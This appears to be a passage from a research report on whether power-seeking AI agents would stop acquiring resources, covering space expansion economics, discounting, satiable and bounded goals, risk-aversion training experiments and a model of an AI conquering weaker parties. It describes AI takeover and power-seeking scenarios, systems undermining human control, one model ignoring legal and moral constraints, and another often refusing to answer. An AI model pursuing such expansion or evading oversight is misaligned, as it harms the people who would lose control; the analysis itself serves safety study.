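Critics of explosive-growth forecasts correctly point out that models of this kind are very sensitive to the exponent. If it is even slightly below 1, growth eventually stops. The economist's objection holds for every row of the table except the first. With an exponent of 0.9, however, the industry stops growing only after expanding about a billionfold, so the limit should not reassure people living nearby.

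If research improves technology as the industry grows, so that A rises in proportion to K^β, the exponent on K becomes α + β. An industry with an α of 0.9 could keep growing at a steady rate if β were 0.1, and its growth would speed up if β were larger. The copper miners did something similar when they offset falling ore grades with better machinery. But β may shrink if each invention is harder to find than the last, and nobody has measured β for an economy run by machines.

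The exponent α is also likely to differ between Earth and space. An agent that doubles its factories on Earth doesn't double the ore available or the heat the planet can radiate, so α should eventually fall below 1. In Bostrom's expansion, every copy arrives at a new site with its own rock and starlight. Machines and materials grow together, so α stays close to 1 until the sites run out, although travel between them would slow growth.

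### Agents without the technology

Bostrom makes an exception for agents that can't acquire resources cheaply, because they may find that expansion isn't worth its cost. This exception covers every AI system today. He adds that expansion may also not be worth its cost to an agent whose rivals have already taken the accessible sites. He says even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology, for example because it would cost more than the agent expected to gain from it.

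This concession helps the economist less than it seems to, because developing the technology uses resources only once, like building the railway in the earlier example. If it took 100 million tonnes of steel to develop the first working probe, an agent that wanted a single asteroid would not develop one, but an agent that expected to reach a thousand would still gain about 900 million tonnes.

The agent also doesn't have to pay for all the development. Companies already have reasons to build robots and automate their factories, so an agent that couldn't afford to develop self-replicating machines could wait until people had done most of the work.

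## Distance, delay and discounting in space

For an agent with working self-replicating probes, the cost of more matter depends largely on its distance. Matter in space lies in clumps with almost nothing between them. The Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years of the Earth, the planets together have little more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and the nearest other star is 4.25 light-years away. The supply curve therefore stays fairly flat while the agent uses up one clump, then jumps when the agent has to travel to the next.

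### From planet to star to galaxy

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) describes the planet, the solar system and the galaxy as natural stopping points for a technological civilisation. He thinks it is much easier to make fuller use of one level than to move up to the next. The table gives his figures for the power available at each level, mostly as starlight, and the distance to the next supply.

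| Level | Power | Compared with the level above it in the table | Distance to the next supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | | 8 light-minutes, to the Sun |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 2 billion times | 4.25 light-years, to the nearest star |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 100 billion times | 2.5 million light-years, to Andromeda |
| All galaxies within reach | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 billion times | none |

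The gaps grow quickly. The nearest star is about 270,000 times as far away as the Sun, and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 600,000 times as far away as the nearest star. But an agent that crosses a gap gains access to at least a billion times as much power. The gaps are like the layer of hard rock above the fifty easily mined tonnes of iron, where an agent that considered only the next tonne would stop too early.

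An agent would also have plenty of resources to use before it left the solar system. The Sun holds more than a thousand times as much iron as the Earth. Taking the Sun apart would need roughly as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years, but fusing less than a thousandth of its hydrogen would release that much. Nobody knows how to mine a star, so this shows only that the energy is there. Stars give off less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, according to Ord, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. An agent that could use this process could get over fifty times as much energy from a star without travelling any further.

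None of this gives the agent a reason to finish with one star before sending a probe to another. As with the second drill, it can do both if each is worth the resources it takes.

### Growth at the speed of light

Factories that copy themselves can grow exponentially only while they have unused material nearby. Suppose an agent's machines double every year and its probes travel at half the speed of light. After 11 years the agent could use about 2,000 stars, but at the density of stars near the Sun, its probes would need about 100 years to reach that many.

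After that, growth depends on how fast the frontier moves. The radius of the settled region grows in proportion to time, t, so its volume grows polynomially, as t³, and the volume added each year grows as t². In the example, the agent has about 2,000 stars after 100 years and about 17,000 after 200. Its holdings grow by a fraction of 3/t a year, which is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years and 0.0003 per cent after a million.

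Bostrom expects the real pattern to be less regular, because matter is unevenly distributed. Resources would arrive in bursts as probes reached nearby planets and stars. Once the frontier had passed the top and bottom of the Milky Way's disc, it could spread only sideways, and the yearly gain would grow roughly as t. More bursts would follow as probes reached nearby galaxies, and the gain would grow as t² again at scales where galaxies are spread more evenly. Eventually the expansion of the universe would reduce the yearly gain to zero.

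### Would a discounting agent stop?

Polynomial growth seems to support a new economic argument that an agent might lose interest in expanding. An agent's discount rate is the yearly rate at which it counts later results for less than earlier ones. At 1 per cent a year, a result loses half its present value for every 69 years it is delayed. After 300 years, the agent in the example would be adding less than 1 per cent a year to its holdings, and acquisitions in the distant future would be worth almost nothing to it today.

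Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks future costs as well as future gains. Suppose a probe launched a century from now will use 10,000 tonnes of steel and bring in a million tonnes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, today's agent values both amounts at 37 per cent of their full size, so the gain is still a hundred times the steel used. For a launch 100 million years from now, both discounted amounts are tiny, but their ratio is the same, so the agent has no reason to plan to stop.

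This is correct if the agent receives the gain when it pays the cost. But it pays when it launches the probe and gains only after the probe arrives. Bostrom allows for this by saying that the discount factors match "modulo a constant factor", and that factor turns out to matter a great deal. Let K be the colony's value at arrival divided by the cost of the probe, r the discount rate, and T the travel time in years. The hop is worthwhile only if

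K × e^(−rT) > 1, or equivalently T < ln(K)/r.

If the colony is worth a billion times the probe, T must be less than about 20.7/r, or about 2,070 years at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. A probe travelling at half the speed of light covers about 1,000 light-years in that time. The table gives the longest worthwhile hop at other discount rates, with the same K and speed.

| Discount rate, per year | Longest hop | Within one hop of the Sun |
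|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 light-years | about 19,000 stars |
| 1% | 1,000 light-years | millions of stars |
| 0.1% | 10,000 light-years | billions of stars |
| 0.01% | 100,000 light-years | nearly all of the Milky Way |
| 0.001% | 1 million light-years | the nearest small galaxies |
| 0.0004% | 2.6 million light-years | Andromeda |

Discounting can therefore limit how far an agent expands, but it is unlikely to keep the agent from the nearest star. For that, the agent would have to value each year's results at less than a tenth of the previous year's. A rate of a few per cent, like an ordinary interest rate, rules out a direct flight to Andromeda but still leaves thousands of stars worth reaching. Bostrom mentions elsewhere in his paper that a very high discount rate could discourage a superintelligence from investing in new technology.

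A billion is probably too low for K, at least when measured in energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, which carries a 30-gram replicator, needs about 10²¹ joules to launch at half the speed of light. Their swarm of collectors around a star like the Sun would capture about 4 × 10³³ joules a year. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, a steady supply of energy is worth 100 times its annual amount, so if the agent sends two probes in case one fails, K is about 200 trillion. With their 500-tonne replicator instead, K would be about 12 million.

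The range changes little between these extremes because it depends on the logarithm of K. The longest hop is about 1,600 light-years with the light replicator and about 800 with the heavy one. Increasing the cost of a probe almost 17-million-fold therefore only halves the range, and so does doubling the discount rate. Economists looking for a limit in space should give more weight to the agent's impatience than to the cost of probes.

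Impatience would also affect how fast the agent travels. Launching a fusion-powered probe at 80 per cent of the speed of light takes about 2,900 times as much energy as launching one at half the speed of light, mostly because the faster probe needs far more fuel to slow down. For a star 100 light-years away, the faster probe arrives 75 years sooner, which roughly doubles the colony's present value at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. If the colony is worth a billion slow probes on arrival, the faster probe adds the equivalent of about 150 million slow probes in present value. The agent would choose the faster probe unless it had a better use for the energy, such as sending slow probes to thousands of other stars.

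### Stepping stones and other complications

The figure for Andromeda assumes a single flight. An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent could cross the Milky Way in hops of a few light-years, even though it cares almost nothing today about the far side. Each colony faces the same choice in turn, and Bostrom's reply works because every hop is short. Such an agent stops only when a gap is too wide, so to reach Andromeda it would need a star or other useful stopping place about every 1,000 light-years. Ord mentions that stars drifting between galaxies might serve as waypoints. If a hundred hops of 25,000 light-years covered the distance, a discount rate below about 0.04 per cent would be enough, which is a hundred times the limit for a direct flight.

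The formula also assumes that every probe arrives and immediately builds its colony, that the discount rate never changes, and that the agent values a distant colony as if it were fully its own, though it may not keep control of it. A constant yearly risk of losing the probe would act like a higher discount rate. With a 0.5 per cent discount rate and a 0.5 per cent risk, the longest hop would be about the same as with a 1 per cent discount rate and no risk.

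K also differs between destinations. Andromeda's value lies in its billions of stars, and the first arrivals would need many thousands of years to reach most of them. But even if K were 10²⁸, the discount rate would have to be below 0.0013 per cent for a direct flight to be worthwhile, which is only about three times the earlier limit.

### Goals tied to one place

So far, this report has assumed that the agent, like the paperclip maker, values resources wherever they are. An agent that wants paperclips on Earth, or the answer to one enormous calculation, has to send something home, and the resources this takes depend on what it sends.

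Results take the fewest resources to send back. A probe that flies out at half the speed of light and reports by radio takes three years for each light-year of distance, compared with two for the outward trip alone. At a discount rate of 1 per cent and a K of a billion, this reduces the longest worthwhile trip from about 1,000 light-years to 700. If the agent has to ship matter back at half the speed of light, the range is about 500 light-years, and the fuel would also lower K.

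Even without discounting, distant computers may contribute very little to a shared calculation. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. The universe cools as it expands, so an agent could do far more computing with the same energy by waiting. But distant galaxies have to send their results before expansion cuts them off, so they must compute while space is still relatively warm. Ord estimates that a billion galaxies helping in this way might do only about as much computing as one galaxy could do by itself in 500 billion years' time. He warns that hardware may never work at such low temperatures, and some physicists dispute that waiting would help.

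Energy is harder to send. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, consider turning distant mass into radiation and beaming it to a receiver such as a black hole. Half of the energy has to go in the opposite direction to balance momentum. The beam also loses energy as the expansion of space stretches its light. Ord expects distances between unconnected galaxies eventually to double every 12 billion years, and a beam that travelled for that long would lose half of its remaining energy. The share that arrives shrinks with distance and falls to zero about 8 billion light-years away, which Ord calculates is the farthest an agent could go, even at the speed of light, and still get anything back. If each galaxy took even a small fixed amount of resources to exploit, those just inside this limit would not be worth reaching.

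In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Dan Hooper (2018) calculates the maximum distance from which a civilisation could fetch whole stars. It would surround each star with collectors and use the star's own light to push it home. If all the light's energy became kinetic energy, a star like the Sun would reach 1.2 per cent of the speed of light after a billion years. Simple mirrors would achieve less than a hundredth of that speed, and Hooper leaves the civilisation to find a better method.

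The stars worth collecting have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass. Heavier stars would mostly burn out on the way, and lighter ones would be too dim to overcome the expansion of space. With a top speed of 10 per cent of the speed of light, Hooper's civilisation could collect suitable stars from up to about 160 million light-years away. In 30 billion years, it would have several thousand times as much starlight at home as it would have had without them. The economist's limit applies here, because a star that uses up its useful life in transit has no net yield. The region that the civilisation could harvest is only about a millionth of the volume that an agent could affect at the speed of light.

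The astronomer Abraham Loeb (2018), in *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, objects that nobody knows how to move stars, and that those like the Sun shine for only about ten billion years. He thinks an advanced civilisation would do better to move to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity already holds a large supply of matter together. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, has around a thousand galaxies. Moving there would suit an agent that wants its resources in one place and doesn't mind where, but it would not help an agent whose goal concerns the Earth in particular.

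### The edge of the reachable universe

An agent with no discount rate and no attachment to a place would still run out of galaxies, because the space between them is expanding ever faster. Galaxies in our own small group stay together under gravity, but the rest are moving away. To see why this sets a finite limit, let a(t) be the distance between two such galaxies at time t, as a multiple of the distance today. In a short time dt, light travels c × dt, where c is its speed. Measured on a map of today's universe, this is only c × dt / a(t). If a doubles every 12 billion years, the sum of these steps over all future time is

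∫ c × e^(−t/17.3) dt = 17.3 billion light-years,

with t in billions of years. Light sent today gets closer and closer to this distance and never passes it. Ord's fuller calculation, which allows for the present rate of expansion, gives 16.5 billion light-years.

He calls everything within that radius the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can currently observe. But much of its matter may be useless. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up about 98 per cent of all matter. No one knows how to use dark matter, and the gas may be too spread out to be worth collecting.

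The distance an agent can reach is proportional to its speed. At half the speed of light, the radius halves to about 8 billion light-years and the volume falls to an eighth. At a tenth of the speed of light, the volume falls to a thousandth. These figures assume that probes stop along the way to regain speed, since the expansion of the universe slows anything that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes launch at half the speed of light and coast, so they reach only about 4 billion light-years.

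The agent also loses galaxies by waiting. About three become unreachable each year, or one in 5 billion of those within reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of them, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it noticeably improves the probes' speed or chance of success. The loss acts like a discount rate of 0.00000002 per cent a year, about 20,000 times smaller than the rate that would rule out a direct flight to Andromeda. An agent that faced no rivals and didn't discount would have little reason to rush.

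Costs need not become prohibitive before the edge of the reachable universe. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times as much large-grained dust in space would make travel beyond our group of galaxies problematic. By their formula, an agent would then have to send about 700 trillion antimatter-powered probes to be confident of reaching one of the farthest galaxies. Launching them would take a little over a year of the energy collected by the swarm they propose around the Sun. That is enormous for one launch, but small compared with the resources of a galaxy of billions of stars. At the edge, the supply curve becomes vertical, and no amount of spending brings the next galaxy within reach.

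The position of the edge depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord uses the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy never changes. Recent results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distant galaxies, have raised doubts about this assumption. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results appear to depart from the standard model when combined with other observations. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds compelling evidence that dark energy is weakening. In one of the paper's models, the data favour a future in which the universe may eventually collapse.

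The evidence is not yet firm. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) notes that several methods of analysis point the same way, but the results vary in strength and are not decisive. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes in which dark energy was constant on average and matter was unevenly distributed. One of their 20 simulated observers still inferred values consistent with DESI's.

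If dark energy weakened only a little, the expansion of space would keep accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies would stay finite. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to end, and the universe didn't collapse, Ord thinks there would be no limit on how many galaxies an agent could eventually reach. But most matter may have decayed by the time its probes arrived, leaving a few particles very far apart. Gathering them might take more energy than they would yield, which would stop the agent's expansion even though it could still reach more galaxies.

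## Goals that need only so many resources

Premise 2 of the objection is that the marginal value of resources doesn't rise as fast as their marginal cost. For an agent that already has everything it wants, that marginal value is zero, so it would have no reason to acquire even a nearly free galaxy.

### Four kinds of goal

Goals differ in how much an agent achieves as its resources grow:

- With a linear goal, each further unit is worth as much as the last. The paperclip maker has a goal of this kind.
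- With a diminishing goal, each further unit is worth less, but the total can grow without limit. An agent that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible gets fewer from each extra computer, because larger primes take longer to find.
- With a bounded goal, the total can keep rising but never passes a ceiling. An agent that wants to maximize the chance that a vault stays shut can always add another wall, but the chance can't exceed 100 per cent.
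- With a satiable goal, a finite amount is enough to achieve the goal fully. An agent that wants 32 paperclips needs about 32 grams of steel.

All four goals fit premise 2 if costs rise, but some other goals don't, at least over a certain range. For example, if a calculation needs 1,000 computers to finish in time, having fewer is no use, so the agent will accept rising costs until it has all 1,000.

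An agent with a satiable goal may behave as if the goal were only bounded. This would weaken the economist's argument even for satiable goals, where it seems strongest.

### Thirty-two paperclips

Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to inspect them and replace any that don't meet the specification. It could then keep repeating the tests in case earlier ones went wrong. Because it can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded, each test raises its expected utility a little, even though it wants only a finite number of paperclips.

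*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a similar case from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Minsky imagined an agent that turned the whole Earth into computers to maximize its chance of proving one mathematical conjecture.

Bostrom says such an agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so, and that it would keep testing only while no other action had a higher expected utility. Even a tiny downside to testing would eventually make it stop, because the benefit of each further test shrinks so fast. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the paperclips are faulty, and each test finds and fixes 90 per cent of the faults that remain. The first test raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the next by 0.09, and so on. If every test also had a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the paperclips,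 the agent would stop after the seventh. If that risk were a thousand times smaller, at one in a trillion, it would stop after the tenth.

This assumes that each test is independent of the others. If the agent suspects that its memory or senses are faulty, repeating a test won't help much, and the agent may want new instruments or more computers instead. But Bostrom points out that, in formal models, information has no value if it will never affect a decision, so an agent that would dismiss a bad result as another hallucination has no reason to run the test.

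He also accepts that an agent may prefer to know less when knowledge takes time or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

An agent would use up a planet to check its paperclip count only if seizing the planet put the paperclips in less danger than leaving it alone. That seems unlikely. Digging up the Earth might cause a geological disaster, and people would resist, perhaps successfully while the agent was still weak. Even a small risk of either would outweigh the benefit of more checking, because after thousands of recounts the chance of a miscount is smaller still.

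This reply works best for a goal that repeats, such as making ten million paperclips every year, because the agent would lose all its later production after a failed seizure. It works less well for a goal that the agent achieves once. After Gallow's milk-fetching agent delivers the milk, it could use any amount of resources to confirm that you got it, and a disaster at that point wouldn't undo the delivery.

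A deadline would help limit the resources an agent has reason to acquire. If the goal is to bring the milk within ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can change the result, so it has no reason to keep checking. But an agent that must make ten million paperclips every year forever has a reason to secure steel for the next million years, even if it never recounts the paperclips.

### One insatiable preference

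Most agents probably want more than one thing. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this makes them harder to satisfy. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare a diver's need for oxygen with the wish to improve the world. The diver will fight for air when the equipment fails but doesn't stockpile oxygen at home. The same person might keep improving the world as long as there were easy ways to do it. An agent with both a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable overall.

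An AI that could satisfy nearly all its goals with one nuclear power station would still prefer to use the rest of the universe for the remaining goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with messy, complicated goals is especially likely to have an insatiable goal like this. For example, if it has 20 goals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 88 per cent.

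They also describe two ways a modest goal could turn out to be insatiable. The AI might never be certain it had succeeded, like Bostrom's agent, or it might want to protect something until the end of time. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might paint it blue. If it worried about aliens arriving in millions of years, the defences could be very large.

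An agent with both satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall, but the insatiable part can be very weak. Suppose the agent's satiable goals are worth 1 in total, and its insatiable preference can add at most 0.01, however many resources it gains. If it would lose everything in a failed attempt to get more, it should accept no more than about a 1 per cent chance of failure. An insatiable preference that grows linearly with resources is far more dangerous. Even if each unit is worth only a millionth, a trillion units are worth a million, and the agent would accept almost any risk to get them. It is therefore important to know whether any of the agent's preferences is unbounded, because a bounded preference can be too weak to justify much risk even if it is never fully satisfied.

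The comparison with people also includes a condition about cost. Yudkowsky and Soares hope their readers would keep improving the world while the ways to do so "looked easy and cheap and fun", and an economist could agree with that entirely.

### When the cost is risk

Diminishing value made no difference to an agent that used up only steel to get steel and knew what each mine would yield. It makes a large difference when the agent might lose what it already has. Suppose an agent holds 100 units and can try for 200, but ends up with nothing if it fails. Let U(R) be the value it places on R units, with U(0) = 0. It will accept a chance of failure p as long as

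(1 − p) × U(200) ≥ U(100), or equivalently p ≤ 1 − U(100)/U(200).

With a linear goal, the limit is 50 per cent. With a bounded goal whose value is R/(R + 10), the limit is about 4.5 per cent, because the agent's 100 units are already worth 0.909 out of a possible 1 and 200 units would be worth only 0.952. The table also gives the limits for larger prizes.

| Goal | Prize of 200 units | Prize of 1,000 units | Prize of a million units |
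|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 50% | 90% | 99.99% |
| Diminishing: √R | 29% | 68% | 99% |
| Bounded: R/(R + 10) | 4.5% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| Satiable: needs 32 units | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Valuing each additional resource less than the last does not by itself make an agent cautious. When the prize is large enough, the agent that values the square root of its resources accepts nearly as much risk as the linear agent. The bounded agent never accepts more than a 1 in 11 chance of failure, even if it could win the whole universe.

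However, the chance of failure depends on the agent's power. An agent that would refuse the gamble at 10 per cent would accept it at 1 per cent. With the same bounded goal, the greatest risk it will accept to double its holdings from R units is 5/(R + 10), which is 4.5 per cent at 100 units, 2.4 per cent at 200, 1.2 per cent at 400 and 0.6 per cent at 800. If every doubling carries a 1 per cent risk, the agent stops at 800 units.

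But a larger agent is presumably harder to resist. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each doubling, it always stays below the limit, so the agent never stops. Its total risk of ruin over all possible doublings is about 2 per cent. As with rising costs in general, whether the agent stops depends on how fast the risk falls compared with the value of further resources.

Even the zeros in the last row of the table could easily change. If expansion carries no risk, the satiable agent is indifferent to expanding, and a small wish to recount its paperclips would be enough to make it expand.

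### Satisfying cheap preferences

Some researchers hope to use satiable goals. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give AI systems nearly anything they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as nobody catches the systems undermining human control. The most likely candidate is a system that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. A developer could provide that score with almost no resources and without changing the model that people use. The paper compares this preference to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal to eat if they had to, but hunger doesn't make people dangerous when they can get food honestly.

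To find out how much is enough, the developers would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever it most prefers that takes few resources to provide. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the system was indifferent between the two. By the formula above, a system with only such preferences would then risk its reward only on a plan with less than a 1 per cent chance of failure, provided it trusted the developers to keep providing the reward.

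The evidence so far is limited. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 read a draft of the proposal and was offered donations to charity. It denied having lasting preferences, and in one of two attempts it declined to choose.

The insatiable-sum argument also applies here. If 90 per cent of a system's unintended preferences need few resources to satisfy and 10 per cent are ambitious, satisfying the modest ones leaves it free to act on the ambitious ones. Redwood Research acknowledges this but notes that the modest preferences would still give the system some reason to hold back, because it would lose its reward if caught. A preference can also sound modest when it isn't, since some systems might want a high score for its own sake while others want it as a means to long-term power. The proposal isn't meant to restrain systems vastly more powerful than people.

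### Training for risk aversion

Developers could instead try to shape how an AI values resources, whatever its final goal turns out to be. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. The function is bounded, since u never exceeds 1. With α at 0.01, $394 is already worth 98 per cent of the maximum, so the AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of owning the universe. Such an AI could be cheap to bargain with.

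Making the AI even more cautious could backfire. If α were much higher, the AI would rather steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty than earn $394 with 51 per cent certainty.

With Thornley and MacAskill's function, an agent's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how many resources it already has. This is an advantage over R/(R + 10), which makes an agent more willing to take risks as its resources grow. For example, an agent with R/(R + 10) would refuse an even chance of gaining 20 units or losing 10 when it holds 10 units, but accept it when it holds 100.

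The AI would still always want more. Thornley and MacAskill explain that diminishing utility describes how an agent chooses between gambles, not how hard it will work for another dollar. A risk-averse AI could keep taking every dollar that carried no risk. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method would fail with an AI that was almost certain of defeating people, and intend it for the less powerful systems that would probably come earlier.

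Risk aversion could even increase the demand for resources, because an agent that fears losses has more reason to build defences. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones so much that it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They reply that such an AI would value reducing the harm from a catastrophe almost as much as preventing it, and could achieve some of that reduction with modest resources. They still advise against giving a risk-averse AI an unconstrained goal such as maximizing human welfare, since the AI might take drastic action against tiny risks.

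Companies might not want such cautious systems, because an AI that runs a business has to take some chances. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge-fund trader, who may be careful with personal savings but takes bigger risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards it.

Early experiments have had partial success. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy. The model chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent of the time after training with the best methods.

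In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character for whom extra money and computing power quickly lose their value. They then trained four models to act as if they always had this description in front of them. On two Qwen models, the best versions chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time when the questions came in unfamiliar formats, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On two of Google's Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Character training also made all four models more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

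The intended behaviour can be extremely cautious. One question offered the model two bets, either of which might lose it $70,000. The right answer was to take an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000 over a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. The bank account was imaginary, so the model's answer is only weak evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to seize resources.

### Lazy AI

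Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that attempts to make AI less ambitious would last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, also on their book's website, they discuss an AI that tries to avoid effort. Such an AI could build a harder-working AI to do its work, just as a very lazy person would create a hard-working servant if that were easy. It might even remove its own laziness if that took little effort. An AI that accepts any plan that is good enough (a "satisficer") could also build a harder-working AI, because it has no reason to prefer a more modest plan.

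This argument depends on what the agent prefers to use less of. If it cares only about its own effort, it can pass the work to a servant. If it cares about all the resources that anyone uses on its behalf, the steel its servant uses matters as much as the steel it uses itself.

Turner developed a method with a similar aim, called attainable utility preservation. It rewards an agent for completing its task and penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Extra resources would usually increase that ability, so the penalty discourages the agent from acquiring them. The method made agents more careful in small simulated worlds, but Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents power-seeking. He also proves that incentives to seek power arise under many ways of making decisions, not only for agents that always choose the best plan, so designing an agent to settle for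 a "good enough" plan isn't much protection by itself.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to limit its efforts would produce only a "surface patch", which would not survive as the AI became smarter and modified itself. They think planning that pushes the world in one direction is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and then holds back. They present this as a lesson of past research but don't test it. Thornley and MacAskill, by contrast, think the risk-averse utility function they propose is only slightly more complex than a linear one, though they admit that nobody can easily predict which kind of AI will count as simpler for the purposes of training.

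Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies have a reason to train persistence because customers don't want an AI that gives up early. This is a stronger reason to doubt that AIs will be lazy than to doubt that their goals will be satiable, because an AI can work very hard on a task and still pursue nothing further once it has finished.

### What kind of goal training produces

Nobody knows which of the four kinds of goal today's training methods tend to produce. Thornley and MacAskill think training could reinforce a drive to acquire resources, because systems need resources to complete many of their training tasks. Redwood Research sees signs that some systems have a drive to get high scores, which would take few resources to provide. One system could have both drives.

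The most direct measurements come from questions about gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens in a game and a certain number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.29 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, which is perfect risk neutrality on their scale. Across a wider set of tests, they found that newer models more often choose the option with the highest expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol did so with surprisingly little regard for the stakes or for legal and moral constraints.

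Among Anthropic's recent models, Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, although its answers changed with how the researchers presented the question. Opus 5.5 very often refused to gamble or to answer. More capable models therefore do not inevitably become more risk neutral.

The trend towards risk neutrality in newer models doesn't show that their goals are linear, because small gambles can't distinguish a linear goal from a bounded one. If a token is worth a dollar, Thornley and MacAskill's very cautious agent would value the 20-token gamble at 9.5 tokens, almost exactly the figure for GPT-5.6. With a prize of 2,000 tokens, the same agent would value the gamble at about 69 tokens, while a linear agent would value it at 1,000. Mikaelson and colleagues included larger prizes in other tests, but they warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it can act for itself.

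## Rivals, resistance and the control of subordinates

Somebody may already own the iron that an agent wants. The owner can defend the deposit or use it up first, and either response can raise the cost of expansion well above the cost of digging.

### An economy where the strong take from the weak

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) places the paperclip-making AI in a "jungle economy", adapted from a model by Piccione and Rubinstein (2007). In this economy there are no property rights, everyone is ranked by strength, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and always has a use for more, it takes everything.

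That version assumes the AI already has its power. Gans then lets the AI start with no strength and pay for each increase. The total cost of power is convex, meaning that each step up the ranking costs at least as much as the one before, which is the economist's premise 1 applied to people instead of ore. Let s be a person's place in the ranking, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and f(s) the resources held by people at that place. If c(y) is the cost of rising to place y, the AI chooses y to maximize

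∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The AI takes everything if f(s) > c′(s) at every level s on the way up, so that each increase in power brings in more than it costs. If the difference between gain and cost never grows as the AI rises, we need only check that the last step, past the strongest person, is worthwhile.

Suppose a hundred people each hold one unit, and passing the nth weakest costs the AI 0.02n units. The AI stops at the fiftieth person, where the marginal cost reaches one unit, having spent 25.5 units to take 50. If the cost is instead 0.008n, passing the strongest person costs 0.8 units, so the AI takes all 100 units at a total cost of 40.4. The marginal cost rises at every step in both cases, but in the second the AI runs out of people before that cost reaches one unit.

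The AI also has to gain power over weaker people before stronger ones, because it begins with nothing and needs what it takes from the weaker to control the stronger. Its first gains must therefore require no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually expect an AI to make these gains through persuasion or trade.

The model probably makes conquest look too easy. It assumes that the AI can use the power it has acquired without using up resources, and that people can neither join forces nor spend more on defence when they anticipate the threat from the AI.

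### Would an AI build a stronger successor?

Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI may refuse to acquire any power, because it could get power only by building something it could not control.

The argument also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs one that specialises in power. The paperclip maker then faces the same control problem that people face with AI. The specialist has different interests, wants more resources than the paperclip maker can spare, and would become the stronger of the two. Since it wants only power, it would take the paperclip maker's resources along with everyone else's and leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore never switches it on. It can safely use AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power and the same reasoning deters them from building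 a power-seeking AI.

If this is right, the AI can get resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off. That is a little too strong even on his assumptions, because a paperclip maker that bought a lot of steel would raise the price for other buyers, although the sellers would gain.

Gans acknowledges that his argument depends mostly on the two assumptions. He describes his paper as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held, and he discusses two ways they might fail.

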